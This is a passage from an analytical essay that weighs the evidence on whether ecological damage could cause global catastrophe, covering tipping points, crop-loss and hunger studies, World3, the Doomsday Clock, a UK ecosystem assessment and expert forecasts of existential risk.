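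In 2022, Robert Cowie and colleagues argued the opposite. The official lists cover birds and mammals well but include assessments of few invertebrates, so Cowie's team extrapolated from land snails. They estimated that 7.5 to 13 per cent of all known species may have died out since 1500, around a hundred times the share that Wiens and Saban use. The estimate assumes that land snails are typical of other invertebrates, but they may well not be, because many of them lived on single islands.

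Much of the disagreement is about whether "mass extinction" describes a rate or a total. At 100 extinctions per million species-years, 0.01 per cent of species disappear each year. Losing three-quarters of them at that rate would take about 14,000 years. Geologists would easily count such a loss as a mass extinction, though 14,000 years is longer than the history of farming. At the documented rate for birds, the same loss would take about 50,000 years. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues calculated in 2011 that the loss could take only 240 to 540 years for amphibians, mammals and birds, but they assumed that every threatened species would die out within a century and that losses would then continue at the same pace.

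Wiens and Saban are right that a sixth mass extinction has not happened. Whether one has begun depends on what people do over many centuries, so the phrase is a poor guide to the danger humanity faces this century. Ecosystems can also stop supporting people long before their species go extinct. The northern cod still exists, but the fishery off Newfoundland collapsed in 1992 and put tens of thousands of people out of work.

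### Tipping points

So far these measurements describe changes that build up gradually. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change in a natural system sustains itself. For example, as the surface of an ice sheet melts, it sinks into lower, warmer air, which melts it faster. Past some point, the melting continues even if the climate stops warming.

David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the evidence for such thresholds in 2022. The estimates come mostly from computer models and traces of past climates, and their ranges are wide.

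| System | Warming at which it tips (range) | Time for the change to unfold |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5 °C (1–2) | About 10 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8–3) | 1,000–15,000 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1–3) | 500–13,000 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C (2–6) | 50–200 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4 °C (1.4–8) | 15–300 years |

The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by 160 authors from 23 countries, is more pessimistic. The project behind it says warm-water reefs are already crossing their threshold at 1.4 °C of warming. Parts of the polar ice sheets may also have crossed theirs, which would eventually raise sea level by several metres. The project also warns that the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northwards, could tip at less than 2 °C of warming.

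The strongest direct evidence comes from reefs. Corals that overheat expel the algae that feed them and turn white, a process called bleaching. They can recover if the water soon cools, but many starve. Muser Press reports that heat strong enough to cause bleaching reached about 84.4 per cent of the world's reef area between January 2023 and September 2025, the most ever observed. That figure measures exposure to heat, not coral deaths. An earlier global survey found that reefs lost about 14 per cent of their living coral between 2009 and 2018. Some specialists, among them Peter Mumby of the University of Queensland, think corals may adapt enough for some reefs to survive 2 °C of warming. Reefs are in severe decline, but the claim that nearly all of them have passed a point of no return is still a forecast.

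The Amazon's threshold depends on logging and farming as well as temperature. Trees draw water from the soil and release it into the air, and the wind carries it west, where it falls again as rain. Clearing forest in the east therefore dries the forest downwind. Nico Wunderling and colleagues simulated warming and deforestation together in a 2026 study in *Nature*. According to the summary in PIK's *Planetary Boundary Initiative Newsletter* (2026), around two-thirds of the forest could become degraded woodland or savanna at 1.5 to 1.9 °C of warming if people cleared 22 to 28 per cent of it. Without further clearing, a change that large would probably need 3.7 to 4 °C of warming.

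People have already cleared 17 to 18 per cent of the Amazon rainforest, and warming is near the lower end of the dangerous range. Satellite data show that much of the remaining forest has been recovering more slowly from droughts since the early 2000s. But the thresholds come from models, and the change would take decades or longer once it began. The study is one of the more hopeful in this field because it suggests that South American governments could avert most of the danger by stopping deforestation, even if the world keeps warming for a while.

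The evidence on the Atlantic circulation is the weakest of these. Instruments have measured its full strength continuously only since 2004, and that record is too short to tell a lasting decline from natural swings. In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100, but some researchers now consider that assessment too optimistic.

Ice on land is an example of committed damage. In November 2026 Su, Rockström and colleagues proposed limits for the frozen parts of the Earth, which might become a tenth planetary boundary. Their limit for ice on land is 27.48 million billion tonnes. The observed amount is 27.63, according to Globaïa, so the world is just inside the limit. But at least 0.64 is already committed to melt, a loss projected over centuries, which would leave at most 26.99, below the limit.

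### Pressure and distance from collapse

Measured by disturbance to the Earth system, today is more dangerous than any earlier time in human history. During the Cuban missile crisis, the air contained about 318 ppm of carbon dioxide, well below the planetary boundary. No war, famine or regional collapse on record changed the whole atmosphere and ocean this much. The ice cores alone would support this conclusion, even without the disputed boundaries.

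But atmospheric carbon dioxide has reached a new high every year since continuous measurements began in 1958, so it would also have been true in 1975 or 1995 to say that the planet was further from its natural state than ever before. Such records show the direction of change. Judging how far away collapse is also requires knowing where it begins, and for most of these systems scientists have only a wide range or no threshold at all.

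Boundary researchers often compare their work to medicine. Thompson recalls Katherine Richardson, who led the 2023 assessment, saying that exceeding a boundary is like having high blood pressure, which raises the risk of a heart attack but is "not a guarantee". In Live Science's *'We're rapidly running out of time'*, Niklas Kitzmann, the lead editor of the 2026 edition, said more bluntly that a patient with such results would go straight to intensive care. Doctors know what a blood test means because they have seen what happened to millions of other patients, but researchers have only one Earth to study, and it has never been in this condition with billions of people living on it.

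Land and oceans have absorbed more than half of the greenhouse gases people emitted over the past 150 years, according to PIK, which sees growing signs that they are losing this capacity. Another study in the PIK newsletter simulated 800,000 years of climate 1,000 times with small random shocks and found that warm periods like the present one recover more easily than ice ages. This is mildly reassuring about natural shocks, but the simulations disturbed the amount of ice and did not add greenhouse gases at anywhere near today's rate.

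These measurements also don't account for the chance of a sudden shock, such as a nuclear war. In simulations, the largest such war cools the world within a few years by several times as much as people have warmed it since the nineteenth century.

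## Evidence on whether ecological damage leads to hunger and social collapse

People have been changing the Earth system at a record rate, yet on average their lives have become longer, richer and better fed. Raudsepp-Hearne, Peterson and colleagues (2010) asked how both could be true in *Untangling the Environmentalist's Paradox*. Technology may have made people less dependent on ecosystems, in which case the damage may never kill very many of them. But the harm may only be delayed, which would make good health today weak evidence of safety.

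### Why welfare rose while ecosystems declined

The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, an international study published in 2005, examined 24 "ecosystem services", the benefits that people get from nature, and found 15 in decline, including fresh water, wild fish and pollination. Over the same decades the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income, rose in every major region. Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues tested four possible explanations for why human development improved while ecosystem services declined.

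The team found little support for the idea that the statistics miss a real decline in welfare. The number of people in extreme poverty had fallen, and access to sanitation had improved fastest in poor and rural countries. The index has kept rising since, apart from a drop during the COVID-19 pandemic. Averages can still hide a great deal of harm. Kemp cites an estimate that fine particles from burning fossil fuels caused 10.2 million excess deaths in 2012. Other estimates are about half that, but even five million is far more than famine now kills in a year, and global life expectancy still kept rising.

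Perhaps food matters more than everything else nature provides. Food production is one of the few ecosystem services that grew, and Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues concluded that its benefits currently outweigh the other losses worldwide. Across countries, they found no correlation between human development and forest cover, water pollution or water scarcity. That is a weak test, since rich countries can import what their own land no longer supplies. Locally, the losses can outweigh the gains. On the Thai coast, turning a small area of mangrove into shrimp ponds increased the total value people got from it, but clearing more reduced that value, because mangroves shelter young fish and hold back floods.

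Technology is the third candidate. Farmers now get far more grain from each hectare, and about 40 per cent of the protein people eat depends on nitrogen fertiliser made with fossil fuels. But greater efficiency hasn't reduced total use. In the period studied, carbon emissions per dollar of output fell by 1.3 per cent a year while the economy grew by 3.2 per cent, so emissions rose by almost 2 per cent a year. Several rich countries have since cut emissions while their economies grew, but the world overall has not. Substitutes also tend to replace only one natural service at a time. One stretch of mangroves, reefs and seagrass provided 19 services, and people had found substitutes for only five.

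The last explanation is a time lag between ecological damage and its effects on people. The Newfoundland cod fishery had such a lag. Its catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, while the fleet was destroying the stock, and the fishery collapsed 24 years later. Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues could neither confirm nor reject a lag for the whole world, because nobody knows how long it would last. Welfare has risen for another 16 years since then, which makes a short lag less likely but doesn't rule out a long one. If the theory allows a lag of any length, it is almost impossible to disprove.

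### Food supply and hunger today

The world's food supply was 2,358 kilocalories per person per day in the mid-1960s, according to Wikiwand's *Dietary energy supply*. FAO's *Food balance sheets 2010–2023* puts it at 3,016 in 2023. The population grew about 2.4-fold over that period, so the total supply roughly tripled. The per-person figures include food that people buy and throw away, so they overstate what people eat. Africa's supply is much lower, at 2,556 kilocalories per person, and has barely changed since 2010.

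About 645 million people were undernourished in 2025, meaning they regularly got too few calories. That is 7.8 per cent of humanity, down from 8.6 per cent in 2022, according to WHO's *UN report* (2026). The number of undernourished people is still 61 million higher than in 2019, according to IPES-Food's *UN Hunger Report 2026* (2026). Africa now has more hungry people than Asia, 309 million against 292 million, though its population is much smaller. The UN bases its hunger estimates partly on the food supply figures, so the two aren't independent evidence.

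If the record food supply were shared equally, nobody would be undernourished. Hunger today therefore mostly reflects poverty and war rather than a global shortage, which fits what famine researchers have found. It also depends on energy prices, because farmers use fertiliser to grow more than their soil alone would allow, and the price of fertiliser depends on the price of natural gas. UN agencies had expected 503 million people to be hungry in 2030, but this year's conflict in the Middle East raised energy and fertiliser prices, and they now expect 510 to 520 million, before allowing for El Niño.

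### How much food warming could cost

Warming is probably already making harvests smaller than they would otherwise be. In *Climate change has likely already affected global food production*, Ray, West and colleagues (2019) compared weather and yields of the ten main crops in about 20,000 districts. They estimated that climate change had cut the food calories from those crops by about 1 per cent. Ariel Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues (2021) used a broader measure, the output farmers get from a given amount of land, labour and materials. They calculated that it was about 21 per cent lower than it would have been without human-caused climate change since 1961. Production still rose, because better seeds, fertiliser and irrigation more than made up the loss.

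*Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren et al., *Nature*, 2025) is the largest study of future crop losses. It uses yields of maize, soybeans, rice, wheat, cassava and sorghum from 12,658 regions in 54 countries. The study estimates how farmers adapt by comparing how badly heat damaged crops in places with different climates, incomes and irrigation, whereas earlier studies often assumed either no adaptation or perfect adaptation. Farmers in a hot region who lose less in a heatwave than farmers in a mild one have presumably learned ways to limit the damage. The study then assumes that other farmers will respond similarly as their regions grow hotter and richer.

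Even with this adaptation, each degree of global warming cut production by about 550 trillion kilocalories a year, or 4.4 per cent of present production. The study's figure for this loss, 120 kilocalories per person per day, implies a future population of about 12.5 billion. Shared among today's 8.3 billion people, the loss would be about 180 kilocalories each a day.

Viglione (2025) reports in *Staple crops yields face 'substantial losses' in warming world* that under moderate emissions, yields at the end of the century would be 11.2 per cent lower than without further climate change, or 12.7 per cent lower if farmers did not adapt. Under high emissions, the loss of calories would be 24 per cent (Stanford University, 2025). The worst losses would be in rich regions that grow much of the world's grain. American maize yields would fall by 45 per cent in the most extreme scenario, because farmers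 there have chosen varieties for high yields in a mild climate and have had little reason to prepare for heat. Rice yields would hardly fall, because rice benefits from warmer nights. Yields of cassava, a root crop that many of the poorest people in Africa depend on, would fall by up to 40 per cent.

Jonas Jägermeyr, a crop modeller at Columbia University, thinks these results are probably too pessimistic because they leave out any adaptation that farmers don't already use. e-mc2.gr's *Climate crisis could hit yields of key crops even if farmers adapt* quotes him and mentions a 2022 study he worked on, which simulated plant growth instead of analysing past harvests. In that study, timely changes to the growing season raised yields by 12 per cent. *A global dataset for the projected impacts of climate change* collects many such simulations. The median yield loss was 6.2 per cent without adaptation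 and 1.6 per cent with it, but the results vary widely. For maize, a quarter of the simulations show losses of more than 18 per cent per degree of warming, and another quarter show losses of about 1 per cent or less, or gains.

These losses are relative to a world without further warming, so a 24 per cent loss doesn't mean 24 per cent less food than today. Suppose yields would otherwise grow by 1 per cent a year for 75 years, and the population rises to 10.3 billion. After a 24 per cent loss, there would be about 29 per cent more food per person than now. If yields would otherwise grow by only 0.5 per cent a year, there would be about 11 per cent less. The effect on hunger therefore depends as much on future plant breeding and investment as on the climate.

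Economic models that include markets predict fairly small effects by 2050. *Ozone pollution reduction partially offsets the negative impact of climate change mitigation*, a 2026 study, estimates that warming will put about 7.5 million more people at risk of hunger by then, with most of the models giving between 5 and 39 million. A carbon tax strict enough to limit warming to 1.5 °C raises farm prices more than six times as much as the warming does, because it makes land and production more expensive. Governments could offset that by supporting the poor. These models usually describe gradual changes in average harvests, but a famine is more likely to begin with a few very bad years.

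### Harvest failures in several regions at once

Trade can make up for one region's bad harvest, but it helps less if several breadbaskets fail at once. A few breadbaskets, in countries such as the United States, Brazil, China and India, grew 56 per cent of the world's wheat and maize and 73 per cent of its soybeans in 2012, according to *Multi-hazard exposure and vulnerability drive rising agricultural risk in global breadbasket regions*.

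If five breadbaskets each had a bad year one year in four and their weather were unrelated, all five would have a bad year together about once in 1,000 years. But El Niño and large waves in the jet stream can cause droughts and heatwaves on different continents in the same season, so bad years coincide more often than that.

*Weather Extremes Shock Maize Production*, a 2024 review, cites an analysis of data from 1961 to 2016 which found that the annual probability of harmful weather in every maize breadbasket at once rose from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent. If it stayed at the higher rate, the chance of at least one such year in the next 30 would be about 28 per cent, compared with 21 per cent at the old rate. Harmful weather does not always make crops fail, so such a year might mean moderately poor harvests everywhere.

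Moderately poor harvests everywhere could still be serious. *Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events* (2026) used climate simulations to study years in which the total breadbasket area in drought beats the previous record by at least 5 per cent. No single region needs an unprecedented drought for this to happen. Climate models differ on how common drought will become in these regions. At 2 °C of warming, their average shows more drought in most places, but the worst-case models are also plausible, according to *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes* (2026).

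The grain fed to animals is a large reserve of food for people. People eat 45 per cent of the cereal supply directly, and farmers feed 35 per cent to animals. If the harvest fell by a tenth, cutting animal feed by more than a quarter would cover the loss without anyone having to eat less grain. Grain stores could also cover part of the gap for about a year, although China holds about half of them. In practice, livestock owners in rich countries can outbid poor families for grain. Governments can also worsen shortages by banning exports, and the share of cereals traded internationally rose from 16 to 20 per cent between 2010 and 2023.

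The food crisis of 2007–08 is a small-scale example. Wheat, maize and rice prices more than tripled, even though no global harvest had collapsed. Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to higher oil and fertiliser prices and the use of crops for fuel. The crisis pushed many poor people into hunger, and riots broke out in dozens of countries, but it did not cause mass deaths on a global scale. Nobody has seen how governments would respond to a cereal shortfall of 10 or 15 per cent lasting several years, and researchers studying famine after a nuclear war could only make assumptions about their response.

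### World3 and The Limits to Growth

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a much older computer model, World3, to simulate the whole path from growth to collapse. They presented it in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business leaders. World3 links population, capital, agriculture, pollution and non-renewable resources such as oil and metals. *The Limits to Growth model* (Herrington, 2022) explains that it uses system dynamics, which simulates how quantities affect one another over time through feedback and delays.

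Two feedback loops make the simulated world grow. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later. More factories produce more goods, some of which become new factories. Growth then uses up the easiest deposits of fuel and ore, so extracting each tonne takes more machinery, and less output is left to replace worn-out factories. Once factories wear out faster than people replace them, industry shrinks. Farms lose fertiliser and equipment, health services decline and death rates rise. Because of the delay between generations, the population keeps growing for years after output has begun to fall, which makes the collapse worse.

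This is the "standard run", in which people carry on as before. A commentary on the website Resilience dates the run's fall in industrial output to the mid-2020s and in population to the mid-2030s. With twice the resources, pollution causes the collapse instead. With very rapid technological progress, population levels off and the declines come late in the century. Only a run in which people deliberately stabilise population and industry avoids overshoot.

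Graham Turner compared the model with real data in 2008 and 2012 and found that the standard run fitted best. Herrington, who has since joined a Club of Rome commission, repeated the comparison with newer data and a later version of the model in *Update to limits to growth* (2021). The two runs closest to the data were the one with twice the resources, which ends in collapse, and the one with rapid technological progress, which does not.

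Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model itself. They used a computer to vary 35 of its settings, such as how long factories last, and kept the values that best matched data from about the past 50 years. The new version's peaks are higher and come a few years later, but it still shows a collapse in the coming decade. The table shows the gap between model and data for some of the variables; lower numbers mean a better fit.

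| Variable | Standard run | Recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| All variables, weighted | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Population | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Industrial output | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Food per person | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Non-renewable resources | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Human welfare | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The total error fell by 18 per cent, mostly because industry, services and pollution fitted better. Food and resources, which matter most for the predicted collapse, fitted slightly worse, and the error for welfare doubled. Some of the data are also rough substitutes, with fossil fuel use representing all non-renewable resources and carbon dioxide representing all pollution.

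World3's good fit to the data so far is poor evidence of a coming collapse, because its runs with and without a collapse look similar until the peak. If someone initially gives collapse and a soft landing equal odds, and both runs match the data equally well up to 2020, the odds should stay equal, however close the match. Herrington's comparison came close to this situation, and she found that the runs differ much more after 2020. Simply extending the trends of 1972 would also have matched much of the later growth, so the fit supports World3 only where it is better than that. A model with 35 adjustable settings can also fit the past more closely without forecasting any better. A fairer test would fit the model to data up to, say, 1995 and then check it against the years since.

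*Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) cites a 1976 finding that small changes to some of World3's settings greatly altered its results, so the modellers had to tune those settings. Economists also objected early on that scarcity raises prices, which encourages people to find substitutes. Supporters correctly reply that the original team offered scenarios rather than predictions, and that collapse occurred under many different assumptions. But all of those scenarios share World3's basic structure, which treats the planet as a single region without governments, trade or war.

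Kemp thinks the argument cannot be resolved, because no evidence can rule out a future invention or confirm the collapse before it is under way. That seems too pessimistic about the recalibrated model, which can be tested fairly soon. It will have failed if industrial output and food per person are still rising in the late 2030s. Food per person was still rising in 2023. Such a failure would not disprove the more general idea that growth combined with slow feedback can carry people past a limit before they notice, as happened with the cod fishery.

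### The argument about chains of failure

War and politics, which World3 leaves out, are central to Kemp's view of the danger. *Climate Endgame*, which he co-wrote, argues that warming could contribute to a global catastrophe through famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease, and that these could reinforce one another. Studying each hazard separately would therefore miss most of the deaths. For example, a drought might raise food prices and bring down a weak government, and the resulting war would stop farmers from planting.

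They also argued that scientists have neglected the worst cases. Kemp reports that in a survey of IPCC authors, over 60 per cent of those who responded expected at least 3 °C of warming by 2100. Yet fewer than 10 per cent of the mentions of temperature rise in IPCC reports refer to 3 °C or more, partly because governments asked for research on their targets of 1.5 and 2 °C. Cheap renewable energy has also made the highest emissions scenario much less likely. In late 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming this century. But the climate could respond more strongly than expected, so 4 °C remains possible, and few studies have examined how that would affect societies.

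The evidence for individual links is uneven. Kemp's best example is a review by Catherine Richards and colleagues, who used 41 studies to trace connections between climate change, food insecurity and societal collapse. He concludes that climate change can make violence worse where governments are weak or ethnic groups are already divided. In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues asked 11 specialists to estimate the share of civil war risk that climate had influenced over the past century. Their best estimates ranged from 3 to 20 per cent, and they thought poverty, weak states and earlier violence mattered more. They expected the influence of climate to grow with further warming.

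Researchers disagree about whether the severe drought that began in Syria in the winter of 2006–07 helped cause the civil war that began in 2011. Colin Kelley and colleagues argued in 2015 that climate change had made such a drought two to three times as likely, and that failed harvests drove as many as 1.5 million people into cities where unrest later broke out. Jan Selby and colleagues replied in 2017 that far fewer people had moved because of the drought, and that there was no good evidence that these migrants had helped to start the uprising. Because the causes of even this recent, well-documented war are disputed, forecasts that ecological damage will lead to hunger and social collapse worldwide in 2075 deserve little confidence.

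Kemp illustrates this kind of forecast with a scenario in which governments respond to 4 °C of warming by spraying sunlight-reflecting particles, international tensions rise, and a nuclear war breaks out. The war ends the spraying, temperatures jump, and new pandemics kill the weakened survivors. Each extra step makes a particular scenario less likely. If five steps each had a 1 in 5 chance of following from the last, the whole sequence would have a 1 in 3,125 chance. But many sequences are possible, so the chance that any one of them happens is higher. A single disaster can also make several later steps more likely. The scenario shows that such a chain is conceivable but gives no way to estimate its probability.

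The philosopher William MacAskill is less worried. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he found it hard to see how even very high warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation, which he defined as losing the ability to make most industrial technology. He argued that in most regions, even 15 °C of warming would not push temperatures past the lethal limit for crops.

Kemp replies that MacAskill has addressed whether large-scale farming would remain possible, which is an easier question than whether societies would collapse. History supports Kemp. China could still grow crops during the Great Leap famine, as could Bengal in 1943, but millions starved in both places. Yields can also fall sharply at temperatures that don't kill the plants, as the projected losses of American maize show.

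MacAskill's argument still rules out the simplest route to extinction, a planet too hot to farm. He wrote "directly", so he doesn't exclude indirect routes. Anyone who thinks warming alone could destroy civilisation has to explain why people would fail to use the remaining farmland. Kemp gives plausible reasons, above all war and inequality, but he accepts that nobody knows whether an ecological crisis could lead to extinction.

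### Which links from damage to mass death have evidence

| Link | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Overuse destroys a local source of food or water | Shown: the Newfoundland cod fishery and the Aral Sea |
| Heat and drought reduce harvests | Shown: records from thousands of farming regions |
| Food shortages or high prices kill many people when governments fail or fight | Shown: many famines since 1870 |
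| Further warming reduces the world's crop calories | Modelled: most studies agree on the direction but not on the size |
| Several breadbaskets have bad years together more often | Modelled, with some support from data since 1961 |
| Drought contributes to civil war | Disputed: probably a minor cause in some cases |
| A global food shortage leads to widespread state failure or a major war | Conjecture |
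| Ecological damage kills a tenth of humanity | Conjecture |

The good evidence linking ecological damage to hunger and social collapse is mostly local, or concerns harvests rather than deaths. The greatest uncertainty is how countries would respond to a poor harvest. A loss of 10 per cent of the world's crops might kill very few people if countries kept trading and fed less grain to animals, or many millions if they closed their borders and fought over what was left. Crop models can't be used to predict which would happen, and no past famine was large enough to show how the whole world would respond.

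## Expert judgements and forecasts of catastrophe

Global ecological collapse has never happened, nor has a nuclear war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so any estimate of their probability has to rely on people's judgement rather than a count of past cases. Forecasters and experts have put the chance that nuclear weapons will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at a few per cent. No comparable forecast seems to exist for ecological collapse.

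Kemp points out that neither the IPCC nor IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, directly addresses questions of catastrophe. Some popular writers have. Mark Lynas, in *Our Final Warning*, concluded that 4 °C of warming could threaten a global collapse and that 5 or 6 °C could lead to extinction. David Wallace-Wells, in *The Uninhabitable Earth*, guessed that humans would survive any warming now foreseeable. Kemp finds Lynas more convincing because Lynas relies on evidence from the geological past, but regards both conclusions as individual guesses.

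### The Doomsday Clock

The best-known expert judgement is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published since 1947. Midnight stands for catastrophe. According to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, the magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided where to set the hands until he died in 1973. Today a board of 18 experts, in fields from nuclear science to diplomacy, meets twice a year and announces the time each January. To set the clock, they consider figures such as the number of warheads and the level of carbon dioxide in the air, as well as what governments are doing.

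| Year | Time to midnight | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 2 minutes | The United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs |
| 1962 | 7 minutes | No change since 1960, even during the Cuban missile crisis |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | Talks between Washington and Moscow had almost stopped |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | The Cold War was over and the two countries had agreed deep cuts in long-range weapons |
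| 2026 | 85 seconds | The Bulletin cited an arms race, three conflicts involving nuclear powers, climate change, and new biological and AI risks |

The Clock has no stated scale, and treating its settings as proportional to risk gives impossible results. Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962, when the Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight, at between one in three and even. A setting of 85 seconds is about five times closer to midnight, but five times either figure is more than 100 per cent. The starting point was also arbitrary. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* recounts that the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the hands at seven minutes to midnight because that position "suited my eye". The hands moved back by seven minutes in 1991 and forward by one second in 2025, and no rule links either step to a change in probability.

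The Bulletin did not move the Doomsday Clock's hands during the Cuban missile crisis. Kennette Benedict, a former director of the Bulletin, explained in a question-and-answer piece, republished by Transcend Media Service as *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015), that too little was known at the time about the standoff or how it would end. In 1963 the Bulletin moved the hands back to 12 minutes because Washington and Moscow had set up a direct line and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. The Clock's record therefore shows 1962 as safer than any year since 2007, and Steven Pinker has cited this as a reason not to take the Clock seriously. The hands also stayed in place when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a month after that year's announcement, and remained at 100 seconds until the following January.

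Rabinowitch answered that the Clock should reflect basic changes in the level of danger, not the ups and downs of international politics. Benedict adds that it is "not a forecasting tool". That is a sensible aim, but if the Clock was never meant to register a two-week crisis, its present setting can't show that the world is closer to catastrophe now than it was in October 1962. The Bulletin made almost exactly that claim in January 2020, when it moved the hands to 100 seconds to midnight and declared the international security situation more dangerous than ever, "even at the height of the Cold War". UnHerd's *It's time for the doom-mongers to clock off* (2020) replied a week later with Kennedy's odds and the story of the submarine B-59. The reply is good if "the height of the Cold War" means the worst days of 1962, but weaker if the Bulletin meant an ordinary Cold War year.

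The Clock also covers more dangers than it used to. Until 2007 it was about nuclear war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists then added climate change, and its board now considers biology and artificial intelligence as well. Part of the 2026 statement covers "mirror life", hypothetical laboratory-made bacteria built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might evade the normal controls on their growth. Adding dangers can move the hands forward even if the existing ones stay the same, so the 1953 and 2026 settings reflect different sets of dangers.

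Climate change also fits the metaphor badly. Rachel Bronson, another former director, told the University of Chicago that it is much harder to say what "before and after midnight" would mean for the climate, since people might not feel the effects of passing a tipping point until years later. The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* counted 24 moves by 2022, 16 of them towards midnight. The Clock has moved three more times since, always towards midnight, and last moved away in 2010. These moves record how worried one group of well-informed people has been. The world may well have become more dangerous over that time, but the Clock can't separate that from the effect of adding more threats to its list.

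### The British assessment of ecosystem collapse

Intelligence analysts are stricter about how they express this kind of judgement. The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026), the web edition of its January report on biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse, follows British intelligence's rules for describing uncertainty. The Joint Intelligence Committee reportedly wrote the assessment, according to *We Need to Talk About Ecosystem Collapse* (2026), a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI.

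The main judgements carry a confidence rating, which describes how good the evidence is. Many also state a probability, using phrases with fixed meanings. "Unlikely" means about 25 to 35 per cent, "realistic possibility" about 40 to just under 50, and "likely" about 55 to 75. The same probability can warrant different levels of confidence. Someone can be highly confident in giving a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but should have very little confidence in giving the same chance of winning to a football team they have never heard of.

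The analysts have high confidence that every critical ecosystem is degrading and is on a path to collapse if losses continue at current rates. They have low confidence about when collapse would happen. They see a realistic possibility that coral reefs in South East Asia and the northern forests of Russia and Canada will start to collapse from 2030, and rainforests and mangroves from 2050. They use "realistic possibility" to mean that an event is only slightly less likely than not, although in ordinary English the phrase might describe a 5 per cent chance that is worth preparing for.

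The confidence ratings are inconsistent. The dates for reefs, mangroves and the Himalayas have medium confidence in the list of individual ecosystems, but those for reefs and mangroves have low confidence in the summary. The phrase "from 2030" gives no end date, and another passage uses "by 2030 or sooner".

The assessment also drew on 81 biodiversity experts, who helped to choose the ecosystems but were not surveyed about the risk. They voted on which features would make an ecosystem's decline most harmful to Britain, and 70 of the 81 picked the scale of the impact. The speed of collapse got 35 votes, enough to put it among the top five features. An ecosystem region made the final list if it had at least three of those five. The list therefore favours ecosystems whose collapse could be sudden or enormously damaging, so the finding that all of them are in trouble may not apply to ecosystems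 in general.

A larger difficulty is that the assessment describes a "reasonable worst case" and states that it is "not a scientific report". Planners use a reasonable worst case to prepare for something bad but plausible, not necessarily for what they expect. The assessment doesn't make clear whether 40 to 50 per cent is the real chance that the reefs start to collapse around 2030, which would make the worst case almost as likely as not, or the chance within a scenario that already assumes things go badly, in which case the real chance is lower.

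Others tend to leave out caveats like these when they repeat the findings. The RUSI commentary includes them, but it also says that some critical thresholds "are estimated to arrive as soon as 2030", without saying how likely that is.

The analysts did not estimate how many people would die. Their firmest statement about food is that a collapse of production in two or more breadbaskets would almost certainly raise world food prices significantly. They also think that if ecosystem collapse led countries to compete for food, Britain would be unlikely to keep its supply secure unless it had first made its farms and supply chains more resilient. These are serious warnings, but a country can lose food security in this sense long before close to a tenth of its people starve.

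### Numerical estimates

Toby Ord published the most widely quoted probabilities in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance that each of about a dozen dangers would cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years, which he defines as extinction, or a collapse or dystopia from which humanity could never recover. He gave a chance of 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war, climate change, and other environmental damage, such as the loss of species or the exhaustion of a critical resource.

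Ord's figures are one person's opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies how well people predict events, has collected estimates from many people. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and published the results in 2023. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams over several months and could revise them. In 2024 the institute published a separate study of nuclear risk, based on a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters.

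| Source | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe from nuclear war | 100 years | 0.1% |
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe from climate change | 100 years | 0.1% |
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe from other environmental damage | 100 years | 0.1% |
| Tournament (2023) | Any cause kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 9% |
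| Tournament (2023) | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Experts 8%, superforecasters 4% |
| Tournament (2023) | Nuclear weapons cause extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | By 2100 | Experts 0.55%, superforecasters 0.07% |
| Nuclear study (2024) | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | By 2045 | Experts about 5%, superforecasters 1% |

The group figures are medians, so half of each group gave a higher number and half a lower one.

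Ord's 0.1 per cent for nuclear war isn't directly comparable with the tournament's 4 or 8 per cent, because he is estimating a much more extreme event. Suppose the chance of a full-scale nuclear war is 0.1 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent over a century. Ord's figure would then mean that one such war in a hundred ends humanity's prospects for good. The other 99 could still kill billions of people. For the same reason, his equal figures for nuclear war and climate change don't mean that the two are equally likely to cause mass death.

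Ord's 1 in 1,000 figure for climate change is largely an allowance for what scientists don't know. According to *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)*, he doesn't have evidence that extreme warming would cause human extinction, but researchers have neglected the most extreme scenarios. He thinks nobody should be confident that the risk is tiny until someone shows that rapid warming can't drive humans extinct.

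### Where experts and forecasters differ

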